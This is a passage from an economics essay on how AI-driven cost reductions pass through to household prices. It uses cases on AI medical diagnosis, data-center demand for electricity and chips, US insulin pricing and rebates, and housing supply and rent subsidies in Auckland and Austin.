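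The forecast looks better for people who see no doctor now. Khosla stresses that the poorer half of the world, about four billion people, has the most to gain. For someone who would otherwise get no advice, a free and fairly accurate diagnosis is worth a lot, even if the price of an operation stays the same.

### From a correct diagnosis to a lower bill

AI systems already diagnose well. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports on a study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026. Microsoft's system MAI-DxO and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83% of the time, while the physicians, who could consult reference materials, were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80%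 and the physicians scored 47%.

These results measure ability in simulated cases, where nobody has to pay and nobody sues. At least three institutions can keep a correct diagnosis from leading to a cheaper visit, and the first is licensing. American states generally let only licensed people prescribe drugs or operate, so a patient with a free and correct diagnosis may still have to pay a doctor to act on it. Doctors are scarce partly by design. They must complete medical school, pass licensing exams and finish a residency, and only about 36,000 residency places were available in 2022. Gottlieb and colleagues argue that these entry restrictions amplify the effect of public subsidies on doctors' earnings.

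Liability adds a cost even where the law permits a machine to decide. Someone has to compensate patients harmed by a wrong diagnosis. If the developer accepts that liability, it will charge for the risk. If the hospital accepts it, the hospital has a reason to keep a doctor checking the machine's work. A system that is right more often than doctors should eventually be cheaper to insure, but until courts and insurers agree on that, a hospital may pay for both the software and a person to approve its diagnoses.

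Insurance can also delay price cuts. Public and private insurers paid 74% of American health spending in 2024, while patients paid 10.5% out of pocket. Government programs set many fees by schedule. If AI lets a clinic see twice as many patients with the same staff, the fee per visit stays the same until the insurer cuts it, and the clinic keeps the extra revenue in the meantime. Doctors would probably fight such a cut. Gottlieb and colleagues found that when Medicare, the public insurance program for older people, changed its fees, a quarter of the resulting revenue went to physicians personally.

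Even if fees fall, the savings go first to the insurer. They reach the public through lower premiums, lower taxes or higher wages at companies that pay for their employees' cover, and higher wages don't help someone without a job. Patients could bypass all three institutions by asking a chatbot for free, which puts some pressure on what doctors can charge for simple advice but little on the price of surgery.

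### Prices so far

AI of a given ability has become far cheaper. Stanford University's *AI Index Report* (2025) tracks the price of using a model that matches GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. That price fell by more than 99%, from \$20 per million tokens (roughly 750,000 words) in November 2022 to \$0.07 in October 2024. This is much faster than the fall in the price of light but, like that fall, it saves households little money.

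Consumer prices do not yet reflect the forecast that AI will make expertise nearly free. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) describes a fall in inflation due to AI as possible but "not yet evident". College tuition is still rising, although anyone with a phone can already get an AI tutor. Besides teaching, students are paying for a degree that employers recognize, and Khosla concedes that colleges will take longer to give way because people like institutions.

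AI has visibly raised some prices. According to *Massive AI buildout poses latest inflation threat* (Rugaber, 2026), Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were expected to invest \$720 billion in 2026, mostly in data centers. JPMorgan Chase's economists estimated that some memory chips would cost up to 400% more at the end of 2026 than in 2024. Phones and laptops need the same kind of chips. In June Apple raised the prices of its laptops and iPads by about 15% to 25%, and one top model went from \$1,699 to \$1,999. Apple blamed demand for memory from AI data centers.

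Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026) reports that Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, sees the effect in several other markets, including software, construction labor, electricity and water. *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that inflation accelerated in October 2026 and that many of Warsh's colleagues blamed the building of data centers. Their view is plausible for chips, where the link is direct, but the effect of data centers on overall prices is hard to separate from the effects of two other shocks in the same period, the Iran war and American tariffs.

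Warsh expects the price rises to be temporary because high prices encourage suppliers to produce more. Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, is less sure and warns that AI demand could spread beyond high-end chips before supply catches up (Brown and Irwin, 2026, *SF Fed president*). The spending comes first, and the cheaper services, if they come, arrive later. A worker who loses a job to AI during the building boom pays more for a laptop, and perhaps for electricity, without yet having cheaper medical care.

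Among necessities, data centers matter most to households through their effect on electricity prices, and the evidence on that effect is mixed. PJM runs the power grid for 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois and holds auctions to pay power plants to be available in a future year. Its independent monitor, Monitoring Analytics, calculated in 2025 that existing and expected data centers had added \$9.3 billion to the cost of the auction for 2025–26, raising it by 174%. Customers pay these costs through their bills. Yet Wiser and colleagues, in *Factors Influencing Recent Trends in Retail Electricity Prices in the United States* (2025), found that electricity prices tended to rise less between 2019 and 2024 in states where demand grew more.

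The two findings are compatible. Much of an electricity bill pays for wires and power plants that cost the same no matter how much power is used. When a grid has spare capacity, a new data center helps pay for it, and everyone else's share shrinks. Once the spare capacity runs out, the next data center has to outbid existing customers or wait for a new power plant.

### Machines and households as rival bidders

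The same mechanism applies to anything that both machines and people need. Suppose a town uses 100 units of electricity an hour and cannot quickly produce more. A data center arrives that wants 10 units and can pay almost any price, so the price must rise until households give up 10 units. If they cut their use by only 0.2% for each 1% rise in price, which is a reasonable guess for something people need, the price has to rise by 69%. Households then pay 52% more for 10% less electricity. Regulated rates would delay and soften the increase, but someone would still have to use less. If the town could build 10 units of new capacity at the old cost, the price would return to its original level.

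How much can the data center afford to bid? For each unit of electricity, at most

$$b = a\,p - k$$

where $a$ is the amount of AI work it gets from a unit of electricity, $p$ is the price at which it sells that work, and $k$ is its other costs per unit. Better chips and software raise $a$. If competition pushes $p$ down equally fast, the bid doesn't rise, and the benefit goes to whoever buys the work. If customers keep finding new uses for AI, $p$ falls more slowly and the data center can outbid more and more households. So the same improvement that makes an AI doctor cheaper can make it more expensive to heat a home. In the survival condition of Korinek and Juelfs, that raises $c_0$, the cost of staying alive.

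Housing already competes with AI data centers for resources. According to the Minneapolis Fed, the five largest investors in these data centers spent \$200 billion in 2024 and are projected to spend nearly \$1 trillion in 2027, almost a fifth of all private investment in the United States. Yet total investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of the economy since 2018, because spending on housing has shrunk. High interest rates explain part of that decline. Data centers also drive up the cost of construction inputs and may attract money that would otherwise have financed homes.

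Over a longer period, AI could relieve the shortages it now worsens. Khosla expects it to help control fusion reactors and find new deposits of copper and lithium, and robots could build power plants as well as data centers. The economist Jakub Growiec and his co-authors are less confident, and expect physical capital to be the bottleneck. Either way, the effect on households depends on how quickly supply can grow. A chip maker can build another factory within a few years, but a power line needs permission from every county it crosses, and none of the technologies Khosla lists would create more land near city centers.

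## Insulin: a medicine that was cheap to make and expensive to buy

People with type 1 diabetes die without insulin, a hormone their bodies no longer make. Manufacturing it takes little electricity and no land near a city center, and a few companies have long known how to produce it cheaply with genetically modified microbes. Yet in the United States the list price of one common insulin rose thirteenfold between 1996 and 2017.

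### From \$21 to \$275 a vial

In 2018 Gotham, Barber and Hill estimated the cost of producing a standard vial of 1,000 units, which lasts 25 days for someone who injects 40 units a day. *A global perspective on the issue of access to insulin* reports their estimates as \$2.28 to \$3.42 for human insulin, a copy of the natural hormone, and \$3.69 to \$6.34 for most analogues, which are versions altered to act faster or last longer.

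Eli Lilly's Humalog is a fast-acting insulin analogue. The table shows its list prices (the official prices before discounts) from Medical Xpress (2019), KFF Health News' *Why Americans Shouldn’t Feel Grateful For \$137 Insulin* and Business Insider's *The prices for life-saving diabetes medications have increased again*.

| Date | List price per vial | Multiple of a $6.34 production cost |
|---|---|---|
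| 1996 | $21 | 3 |
| 2001 | $35 | 6 |
| February 2009 | $92.70 | 15 |
| September 2010 | $107.60 | 17 |
| May 2017 | $274.70 | 43 |

The price rose by 13% a year on average. The need to recover research spending can justify a high price for a new medicine, but hardly two decades of increases. Greene (2018), in *Testimony for the Record*, written for a US Senate committee, points out that new drugs usually become cheaper once their patents expire, but Humalog was most expensive after its patent expired. He also cites a survey in which more than a quarter of people with type 1 diabetes had rationed insulin in the past year because of its cost.

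According to *The insulin market reaches 100*, Walmart sold human insulin, a cheaper alternative to the analogues, for \$25 a vial, which a Novo Nordisk executive told Congress in 2019 came to \$1 a day for the average user. That price was still at least seven times the production cost. Human insulin also requires a more rigid schedule than the analogues and carries a greater risk of dangerously low blood sugar.

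### Three producers

Eli Lilly, Novo Nordisk and Sanofi sell 96% of the world's insulin by volume and 99% by value, according to *A perspective on global access to insulin* (2019). Studies that Greene cites find strong price competition in off-patent drugs only where at least four manufacturers compete. In 2017 Novo Nordisk raised the list price of its fast-acting insulin by 7.9% to \$275.58, and three months later Lilly raised Humalog by 7.8% to \$274.70. The companies would not have needed a secret agreement to do this, because a seller that expects its rivals to match an increase risks little by raising its price first.

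The University of Toronto team that discovered insulin applied for an American patent in 1923 so that "no one could secure a profitable monopoly". But the university could not manufacture enough, so it brought in Lilly and let the company patent its improvements to the process in the United States. According to Greene, longer-acting insulins extended patent protection into the 1970s, purer ones into the late 1980s, and genetic engineering into this century. These were real improvements, but they also gave doctors a reason to stop prescribing each version around the time other companies became free to copy it.

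By the end of 2015, patents no longer protected 11 of the most commonly sold insulins in the United States, but competitors faced other barriers. *Estimated Sustainable Cost-Based Prices for Diabetes Medicines* (Barber, Gotham and colleagues, 2024) reports that companies have filed more than 70 secondary patents on glargine, a long-acting insulin analogue, including patents on its formulation. One competitor dropped its plan to launch an approved version of glargine after a patent suit. Injection pens generally have more active patents than the insulin inside them.

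Insulin is also harder to copy than an ordinary pill. Living cells produce it, so a company that wants to sell a copy, called a biosimilar, needs its own cell line. It also has to show regulators that its product is similar enough to the original, which has often required a large clinical trial. By the time American regulators approved their first biosimilar insulin in 2015, companies in India and China had been selling them for years, according to *Efficacy and safety of biosimilar insulins compared to their reference products*. The 2015 approval did not add a company to the market, because the product was made by Lilly, which already sold insulin.

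### Competing with higher list prices

American insurers hire pharmacy benefit managers to negotiate with drug makers. The benefit manager draws up the insurer's list of covered drugs, called a formulary, and makers offer a rebate on each vial sold in return for a good place on the list. In an invented example, a maker wants to earn \$90 a vial. It can set a list price of \$90 and pay no rebate, or it can set a list price of \$275 and pay back \$185. The benefit manager keeps a tenth of any rebate and passes the rest to the insurer.

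| | List price $90 | List price $275 |
|---|---|---|
| Maker earns | $90 | $90 |
| Benefit manager keeps | $0 | $18.50 |
| Insurer's net cost if it pays for the vial | $90 | $108.50 |
| Insurer's gain if the patient pays for the vial | $0 | $166.50 |
| Patient's cost before insurance starts paying | $90 | $275 |

The maker earns the same either way, so it has an incentive to choose the price that gets it onto the formulary. The benefit manager prefers \$275, and so does the insurer if patients pay for more than one vial in ten themselves. Patients pay for their own insulin until they reach their deductible, the amount they must spend each year before coverage begins. If the insurer uses the rebates to lower everyone's premiums, people who need insulin subsidize people who don't. Someone without insurance pays \$275 and doesn't benefit from the rebates.

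In 2021 the US Senate Finance Committee documented this competition using the companies' own records. In 2013 Sanofi offered rebates of 2% to 4% for a preferred place on one large benefit manager's formulary, and by 2018 it was offering as much as 56%. The committee also found that makers hesitated to cut list prices for fear of losing their place.

List prices therefore exaggerate what the makers earned. *The Changing Insulin Affordability Landscape* (Murphy, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a US health department report, cites estimates that sales of four leading insulins at list prices rose from \$13.0 billion in 2012 to \$27.0 billion in 2019, while sales after discounts fell from \$8.1 billion to \$5.0 billion. The amount the makers kept of each list-price dollar fell from 62 cents to 19 cents. *Estimation of the Share of Net Expenditures on Insulin* (Van Nuys, Ribero and colleagues, 2021)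 found that middlemen's share of insulin spending grew between 2014 and 2018, particularly that of pharmacies and benefit managers.

### A rebate larger than the price

In March 2023 all three makers announced large list-price cuts, most of which took effect by January 2024. Lilly cut Humalog by 70%, Novo Nordisk cut some products by up to 75%, and Sanofi cut Lantus, its brand of glargine, by 78%. Public anger and new biosimilars contributed, but the timing points to a change in Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes.

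Makers of brand-name drugs must pay Medicaid a rebate, which is roughly

$$R = 0.231P + (P - P_0)$$

where $P$ is the current price and $P_0$ is the launch price adjusted for inflation. The second term takes back any increase beyond inflation. Until the end of 2023 the rebate could not exceed the price, so at worst a maker gave its drug away. Congress removed that limit from January 2024.

Humalog's launch price of \$21 was worth about \$41 by then. At a price of \$275, the formula gives a rebate of \$298, so Lilly would have had to pay Medicaid \$23 for every vial. After a 70% cut, the price is \$82 and the rebate about \$60, which leaves Lilly \$22. These figures are rough because Medicaid uses the average price that makers actually charge wholesalers, but they show why a company might cut its price for purely financial reasons.

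The price cuts also cost the makers less than they appear to. A company that keeps 19 cents of each dollar of list price can cut that price by 78%, stop paying rebates, and earn slightly more than before.

### Lower bills without lower prices

A cap on patients' payments does not limit the price of insulin. Medicare has limited what patients pay for a month's supply of each covered insulin to \$35 since 2023, and some of its plans had done so since 2021. If insulin costs \$100 a month, a patient with this cap pays \$35 and the plan pays \$65, which it recovers through premiums and taxes. If the price then rises to \$275, the patient still pays \$35 and the plan pays \$240. The cap protects patients from the increase but gives them less reason to object to it. Murphy and colleagues say the 2023 cap probably put upward pressure on premiums, because Congress did not keep a discount that insulin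 makers had paid under the 2021 scheme.

Patients' bills have fallen a lot. Murphy and colleagues give these averages for a month's supply, in 2025 dollars:

| How the patient pays | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare | $42.79 | $12.04 |
| Private insurance | $39.13 | $18.26 |
| Cash or assistance programs | $212.81 | $70.93 |

Murphy and colleagues give part of the credit to TrumpRx, a federal website that directs patients to discounts, but the site opened in February 2026, too late to affect these figures.

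Patients report much higher costs. In an American Diabetes Association survey, 72% said they paid more than \$35 a month and nearly 40% more than \$150, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). Some may have added up the cost of several insulins, while the averages are for one month's supply. Pharmacy records are probably more accurate about what people paid, but they can miss patients who didn't pick up a prescription because they couldn't afford it.

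Caps also leave many people out. Twenty-nine states limit what patients with private insurance pay for insulin, but those laws generally don't apply to plans in which the employer pays medical claims directly. Such plans cover 63% of workers with insurance through an employer. ReachMD reports an estimate that state caps extend to about 990,000 privately insured adults who use insulin.

Patients could not pressure the makers by refusing to buy a drug that keeps them alive, so any leverage they had came from voters. The American Diabetes Association (2026) found that more than 80% of Democrats, Republicans and independents alike support a \$35 cap for everyone.

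### California's own label

California tried to lower the price by selling insulin itself. In 2022 its legislature approved \$100 million for insulin under a state label, CalRx. Half was for developing the drug with Civica, a nonprofit manufacturer, and half was for a factory in California. CalRx (2023) expected its prices to be about 90% below brand-name prices.

The insulin arrived in January 2026, after the governor's 2024 deadline. By then the state had used most of the factory money to cover a budget shortfall and arranged to import insulin from Malaysia, according to Bloomberg Government's *For Newsom, 2026 Invites Closer Scrutiny of His Many Promises* (2025). The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) announced that pharmacies would pay \$45 for five pens of glargine, with a suggested retail price of at most \$55. According to the state, most popular brands cost \$89 to \$411 before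 discounts.

Five pens hold 1,500 units, a month's supply at 50 units a day. Barber and colleagues estimate that five pens could sell at a reasonable profit for \$6.50 to \$32.83, and the charity Médecins Sans Frontières buys similar pens for \$2.14 each, or \$10.70 for five. CalRx insulin is therefore cheap only by American standards. Self-paying patients can even get a month of Lantus for \$35 through Sanofi's discount program, but discounts can change or end at any time, which is why California's health officials argue that an open price is worth having.

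Uptake has been small. Hart (2026), in *Newsom Promotes Affordable Insulin*, reports that the state distributed more than 120,000 packs in seven months. That is enough to supply about 17,000 people continuously. Nearly 3.7 million adults in the state have a diabetes diagnosis, though many don't need insulin. The state doesn't know how many packs have reached patients. One Sacramento pharmacist had never heard of the product, although the interchangeable Lantus was on back order. Four insurers had agreed to cover it. Geoffrey Joyce, a health economist at the University of Southern California, called the effort largely symbolic so far.

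At this scale, CalRx can have little effect on the three makers' prices. A public producer could still be useful as a threat to undercut them, but only if it can expand quickly when they raise prices. California gave up the factory that might have let it expand quickly, and according to minutes of a January 2026 meeting (CalRx, 2026), budget limits affect even its publicity.

### Cheap insulin in other countries

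Barber and colleagues compared the lowest available prices in a dozen countries in January 2023. A month's supply of vials of aspart, another fast-acting analogue, cost between \$19 and \$208. Prices were highest in the United States and among the lowest in France. The difficulty of producing insulin cannot explain a tenfold price difference between countries for the same drug.

Other governments regulate prices directly. Belgium requires the prices of both the original drug and its copy to fall once a biosimilar enters the market, and the daily cost of glargine fell by 18.9% after one did in 2016, according to *Off-Patent Biological and Biosimilar Medicines in Belgium*. In low- and middle-income countries, people who buy their own insulin through the public sector pay an average of \$35.40 a year. Even so, only about half of the people worldwide who need insulin can get it, so a low price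 does not guarantee that clinics stock the drug.

Medicines generally became cheap in the United States once enough companies could copy them. Greene notes that many common generics sell for \$4. Insulin would probably always have cost somewhat more than a simple pill, but American rules on patents, approval and rebates account for most of the difference between a \$6 production cost and a \$275 price.

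### How much of a cost cut a few sellers pass on

The same could happen to any necessity that a few automated firms produce. A standard economic model, named after Antoine Augustin Cournot, shows how the number of sellers affects pass-through. Suppose $n$ identical firms each decide how much to sell, and the price falls in a straight line as they sell more. If nobody would buy at a price above $a$, and each unit costs $c$ to produce, the price settles at

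$$P = \frac{a + nc}{n+1}$$

When production costs fall by \$1, the price falls by $n/(n+1)$ dollars. If $a$ is \$300 and automation cuts the cost of a service from \$100 to \$20, the results are:

| Number of sellers | Price before | Price after | Share of saving passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 | $160 | 50% |
| 3 | $150 | $90 | 75% |
| 10 | $118 | $45 | 91% |

A monopolist passes on half of the saving, but the price falls by only a fifth, and customers then pay eight times the production cost.

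The American insulin market did worse than the model predicts for three sellers. In the model, customers buy less when the price goes up, but diabetics cannot safely cut back on insulin. Early users of electric light could go back to gas. The model also assumes that customers choose for themselves, but benefit managers chose the insulin for patients and could gain from a higher list price.

AI might help by making medicines easier to copy. American regulators no longer require comparative trials for insulin biosimilars when laboratory and other tests show close similarity, so more sellers could enter if AI made laboratory work cheaper. AI would do less about patents or rebates. Where only a few sellers remain, giving people money to buy the product may let those sellers charge more. The Medicaid rebate pushed list prices down because the government, as a large customer, could set the terms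 of its purchases, which a jobless household spending a cash payment cannot do.

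## Housing: who gains from new building and who gains from rent subsidies

A home has to be near the places its residents need to reach, so its price includes land, which no machine can produce. Insulin, by contrast, would probably become cheap if more companies made it, because a factory can go almost anywhere. Rent is also the largest bill most tenants pay. Governments have tried both responses to it. Some cities loosened their rules to let builders add homes, and many countries pay part of poor tenants' rent.

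### Auckland's rezoning

Between 2001 and 2018, the adult population of Auckland, New Zealand's largest city, grew by 42% while its number of homes grew by 29%. Rents roughly doubled. In November 2016 the city relaxed its limits on the height and footprint of buildings on about three quarters of its residential land, a change planners call upzoning. This let owners replace detached houses with townhouses or blocks of flats. Permits for new homes rose from about 9,200 in 2015 to 21,000 in 2022 (Greenaway-McGrevy, 2025, *Can zoning reform increase housing construction?*).

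Some of that increase might have happened anyway. To estimate how much, Greenaway-McGrevy used a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other New Zealand urban areas that stands in for Auckland without the reform. An algorithm chooses weights that add up to one and make the mix resemble Auckland as closely as possible before 2016. The estimated effect in a later year $t$ is the gap between the real city and the mix:

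$$\text{effect}_t = Y_{\text{Auckland},t} - \sum_j w_j\,Y_{j,t}$$

Here $Y$ is the outcome, such as permits per 1,000 residents, and $w_j$ is the weight on area $j$. In 2021 Auckland's rate was 12.2 permits per 1,000 residents. Its stand-in's rate was 5.9, about the same as Auckland's before the reform. Greenaway-McGrevy attributes 52,200 of the city's 112,300 permits over the seven years to 2023 to the reform. Those 52,200 permits are equivalent to a tenth of the homes Auckland had in 2016. When he repeated the exercise for 50 areas as if each had carried out the reform, none differed from its stand-in as much as Auckland did.

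Greenaway-McGrevy and So (2024), in *Can Zoning Reform Reduce Housing Costs?*, applied the method to rents on new tenancies, adjusted for the number of bedrooms, the type of home and the neighborhood. Their baseline estimate put Auckland's 2022 rents 26% below the stand-in's, but nearly three quarters of that stand-in was Rotorua, a town of 74,000 people. Their preferred estimate, which leaves out Rotorua to be cautious, is that the reform made rents 21.6% lower than they would have been. Auckland's rents still rose by 18% between 2016 and 2022, while rents in the country's other urban areas rose by 51% on average.

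The estimate for rents is less certain than the one for construction. Auckland lost about 1% of its population during the pandemic, and the rent gap between Auckland and its stand-in is 17% if the comparison stops in 2020. Auckland's gap after the reform was the largest of the 50 areas tested, but its stand-in had tracked it poorly before the reform. On a test that allows for this, Auckland ranked only twelfth in the preferred version. The rent index also ignores floor area, so tenants gained less than it implies if the new homes are smaller. Dupor examines this question in *More eyes on Auckland's upzoning experiment*.

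Later data are consistent with this. Greenaway-McGrevy and So (2026) found in *Regional Variation in Rental Price Inflation* that rents rose by 43% in Auckland over the decade to 2024 and more than doubled in Rotorua, Napier and Invercargill. Across 53 urban areas, rents tended to rise less where the number of homes grew faster, though they warn that this correlation doesn't establish a cause. Lower Hutt, a city near Wellington, began upzoning around 2017. Maltman and Greenaway-McGrevy (2024) estimate in *Going it Alone* that this nearly tripled the number of homes started there and left rents about 21% lower than they would otherwise have been.

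### The case against the Auckland result

*The Auckland myth*, a 2023 article by the economists Cameron Murray and Tim Helm in Fresh Economic Thinking, disputes the Auckland result. The earlier study, by Greenaway-McGrevy and Peter Phillips, compared upzoned neighborhoods with others in Auckland and found about 21,800 extra permits over five years. It left out permits from Special Housing Areas, an interim program that ran from 2013 to 2016. With those permits included, construction climbs steadily from 2013, without a jump in 2016. Greenaway-McGrevy and Phillips also extended the pre-reform trend as a straight line. When Murray and Helm fitted a curve instead, the number of extra permits fell to about 4,500. They add that permits in Wellington grew at a similar pace without such a reform, and that permits overstate the increase in homes because builders demolish old ones.

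Donovan and Maltman (2024), in *Dispelling myths*, reply that developers in the Special Housing Areas were already building under a draft of the new rules, so those permits were an early effect of the reform. Greenaway-McGrevy (2023), in *The Impact of Upzoning on Housing Construction in Auckland*, added those permits to the analysis, and dating the reform from 2013 made its estimated effect larger. The Wellington region is a poor comparison because it includes Lower Hutt. On demolitions, the census counted 64,836 more homes in Auckland in 2023 than in 2018, almost 90% of the number permitted over the relevant period. Maltman is not a neutral judge, since he has written papers with Greenaway-McGrevy, but the census is independent of both sides.

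Murray and Helm wrote that a verdict required a careful comparison between Auckland and similar cities. The synthetic control makes that comparison without relying on a straight line. Helm still finds the rent result "utterly implausible", because people facing rents 28% higher would have moved to another city. Donovan and Maltman answer that moving is expensive and many people stay put. But Helm has a point about the long run, because lower rents attract newcomers, who bid them up again. Greenaway-McGrevy and So also expect migration to erode part of the gain unless other cities build too. The replies are convincing on construction. The reform probably held rents down as well, but the size of that effect remains uncertain.

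Smaller reforms have often achieved little. Chicago allowed denser building near transit stops but got no extra construction, according to a study that Greenaway-McGrevy cites, and Minneapolis had no statistically significant increase in apartment permits by 2022. One likely reason is that when a city allows denser building on only a few plots, builders have few alternatives, so the owners can raise their asking price by most of what the new permission is worth. If the city allows it on three quarters of its land at once, owners have to compete for builders.

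### Austin's building boom

Rents in Austin, Texas, rose nearly 93% between 2010 and 2019, more than in any other major American city. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Austin's Surge of New Housing Construction Drove Down Rents* (2026) reports that the city added 120,000 homes between 2015 and 2024, expanding its housing stock by 30%, compared with 9% nationally. The median rent fell 16%, from \$1,546 in December 2021 to \$1,296 in January 2026, while the national median barely changed.

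Poorer tenants benefited even though much of the new housing was expensive. Between 2023 and 2024, rents fell by 11.4% in the older, plainer buildings and by 2.6% in the newest, most upscale ones. When well-paid tenants move into new buildings, they stop competing for older flats, so landlords have to cut rents to fill those flats.

Austin has no stand-in like Auckland's, so it is harder to say what caused the fall in rents. The city had allowed larger apartment buildings near jobs and transit, and in 2015 it made it easier to build a second small home in a backyard. But several of its best-known reforms came too late to start the building boom. It abolished most parking requirements in 2023 and later cut the minimum plot for a house from 5,750 to 1,800 square feet. Weaker demand also contributed. In the last quarter of 2024, tenants filled 8,586 more apartments than they vacated, but a year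 later they vacated 230 more than they filled, according to GlobeSt's *Multifamily in Austin set for recovery in 2026 as rents decline* (2026).

Rent measures for 2026 vary widely. Axios' *Where rents are falling (or rising) most* (2026) reports that the median rent fell almost 6% in the year to February, while CultureMap Austin's *Austin home to No. 1 biggest drop in rent prices* (2026) reports falls of up to 19% in the year to August, based on listings on the rental site Zumper. But CRE Daily's *Austin Multifamily Rents Rise as Supply Glut Starts to Ease* reports that rents rose by 1.3% in the second quarter, the first quarterly increase since 2022. They were still only about \$120 a month higher than in 2019.

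Private building tends to limit itself because low rents make new projects unprofitable, so developers start fewer. The number of apartments under construction in Austin fell from 26,990 to 16,595 during 2025, although CultureMap Austin's *Austin leads as No. 2 city for most new apartments built* (2026) still ranks the city second in the country for apartments due for completion in 2026. Looser rules can bring rents down to roughly the cost of providing a new home, including the land. Rents can go lower only if that cost falls or someone subsidizes them.

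### How landlords gain from a rent subsidy

Suppose 1,000 households in an invented town each rent a home for \$1,000 a month, and the government starts paying every tenant \$200 a month toward the rent. For every \$10 that housing becomes cheaper to tenants, five more households want a home of their own, because flatmates separate and young adults leave their parents. The rent settles where the extra demand equals the extra supply. If $s$ is the subsidy, $d$ is the number of extra homes tenants want for each dollar they save, and $b$ is the number builders add for each dollar the rent rises, then the rent increases by

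$$r = s\,\frac{d}{d+b}$$

In this town $s$ is \$200 and $d$ is 0.5.

| Homes added per $10 rise in rent | New rent | Gain per tenant | Gain per landlord | New homes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,200 | $0 | $200 | 0 |
| 5 | $1,100 | $100 | $100 | 50 |
| 20 | $1,040 | $160 | $40 | 80 |

If nobody can build, landlords get the whole subsidy. If builders respond strongly, tenants keep most of it and the town gets more homes.

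In *Are Housing Benefit an Effective Way to Redistribute Income?*, Gabrielle Fack (2006) studied an expansion of French housing benefit in the early 1990s and estimated that higher rents absorbed 78 cents of each extra euro, which is close to the top row. In *The Incidence of UK Housing Benefit*, Steve Gibbons and Alan Manning (2006) found that landlords bore about 60% to 66% of the British benefit cuts of the mid-1990s through lower rents.

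American housing vouchers add a second problem. The tenant pays a fixed share of income and the government pays the rest up to a ceiling, so a higher rent below that ceiling costs the tenant nothing. Robert Collinson and Peter Ganong (2018), in *How Do Changes in Housing Voucher Design Affect Rent and Neighborhood Quality?*, found that raising the ceiling by \$1 across a whole metropolitan area raised voucher holders' rents by 46 cents but hardly improved their homes. When Dallas instead set a separate ceiling for each neighborhood, voucher holders moved to safer and less poor areas.

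Tenants in Auckland kept more of the subsidy. Hyslop and Rea (2018), in *Do housing allowances increase rents?*, used a 2005 boundary change that entitled tenants in central Auckland to more support than those just outside. In the second year, support rose by NZ\$6.81 a week more inside the boundary than outside, and rents rose by NZ\$2.44 more (as reported by the Public Policy Institute, 2025), so landlords took about 36% of the extra support. Most of the rent increase came when a new tenant moved in.

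In Finland, two studies found that housing allowances had almost no effect on rents. The allowance changed in steps with a flat's size and the building's age, but Eerola and Lyytikäinen (2017), in *Housing allowance and rents*, found no matching steps in rents. *The incidence of housing allowances* examines a later reform that raised the allowance for small flats by about 70 euros a month, or 30%, relative to mid-sized ones. The difference in rents between the two sizes hardly changed.

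These Finnish results may overlook part of what landlords gained. If only 100 of the 1,000 tenants in the invented town receive the \$200 and nobody can build, the rent rises by \$20 for everyone. Recipients keep \$180 each, while the other 900 tenants pay \$20 more. Landlords collect an extra \$20,000 a month, the same amount the government pays out. A researcher who compared the rents of recipients and non-recipients would find no difference. If small and mid-sized Finnish flats compete for the same tenants, an allowance for one could raise the rents of both. Finnish landlords may still have gained little, but a comparison within one market cannot settle the question because it cannot measure a rise that everyone in that market pays.

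Mass job loss would bring a country closer to the case in which every tenant receives the subsidy. Recipients could no longer gain much at the expense of other tenants, because few tenants would go without the subsidy. But a payment that only replaces lost wages doesn't let tenants spend more than they could before. With such a payment, rents need not rise above their old level, though they would fall less than if displaced workers received nothing.

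### Who can stop building, and who can stop a subsidy

Until 2010, seven city and district councils governed the Auckland region, each with its own planning rules. Parliament merged them into one council and required it to write a single plan for the whole region. Greenaway-McGrevy, in *Causes and Consequences of Zoning Reform in Auckland*, calls the merger an important precursor to Auckland's upzoning. In a small district, neighbours of a proposed apartment block can vote, but most people who would move into it live and vote elsewhere. A regional council answers to both groups.

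Tenants were still a minority, about 41% of Auckland's households in 2018. Some homeowners gained from upzoning, because the right to build more makes a large plot more valuable, but homeowners may also lose light, parking and quiet when their neighbors build. Murray and Helm quote an Auckland resident who accepted denser building on the understanding that public transport would improve, and who now sits in traffic jams on Saturday mornings.

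Owners can also resist new building without winning an election. A residents' association in Wellington submitted evidence from Helm to a planning hearing, and the commissioners concluded that planning rules did not play a dominant role in housing affordability there. New Zealand's two largest parties agreed in 2021 to make the biggest cities allow three homes of three storeys on most plots. Greenaway-McGrevy and So report that by March 2024 only two councils had put the law into effect, and a new government had promised to repeal it.

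A rent subsidy gives tenants less protection against a policy reversal than new building does. If a council restores its old limits on building, the flats already built remain, though their effect on rents can fade if the population keeps growing and building doesn't. In April 2011 the British government lowered the maximum housing allowance for private tenants from the local median rent to the 30th percentile, so that it fully covered only the cheapest 30% of homes. Fetzer, Sen and Souza (2019), in *Housing insecurity, homelessness and populism*, found that the cut significantly increased evictions and personal bankruptcies. Even if landlords bear part of such a cut through lower rents, as Gibbons and Manning found for the 1990s, a tenant who falls behind can lose the home before rents adjust.

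Allowing more homes to be built can also help governments provide housing directly. Government bodies started 3.1% of new homes in Auckland in the decade before the upzoning and 9.9% in the six years after it, according to Greenaway-McGrevy (2024). A public landlord, like a private one, needs less land per flat if it is allowed to build six on a plot. Austin combined the two approaches through bonds for affordable housing. Voters approved \$250 million in 2018 and another \$350 million in 2022, the latter with 71% of the vote.

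### What robots could and could not make cheaper

Robots could reduce the cost of laying bricks, installing pipes and repairing roofs, but not the cost of land. The table breaks down the monthly rent of similar flats in two invented cities, then halves the costs that depend on labor and materials.

| | Expensive city | Cheap city |
|---|---|---|
| Land | $1,800 | $150 |
| Construction | $900 | $600 |
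| Upkeep and management | $300 | $250 |
| **Rent** | **$3,000** | **$1,000** |
| Rent after construction and upkeep costs halve | $2,400 | $575 |
| Fall in rent | 20% | 43% |
| Land's share of the new rent | 75% | 26% |

A tenant in the cheap city could then live on much less, but rent in the expensive city would still be \$1,800 even if construction and upkeep were free.

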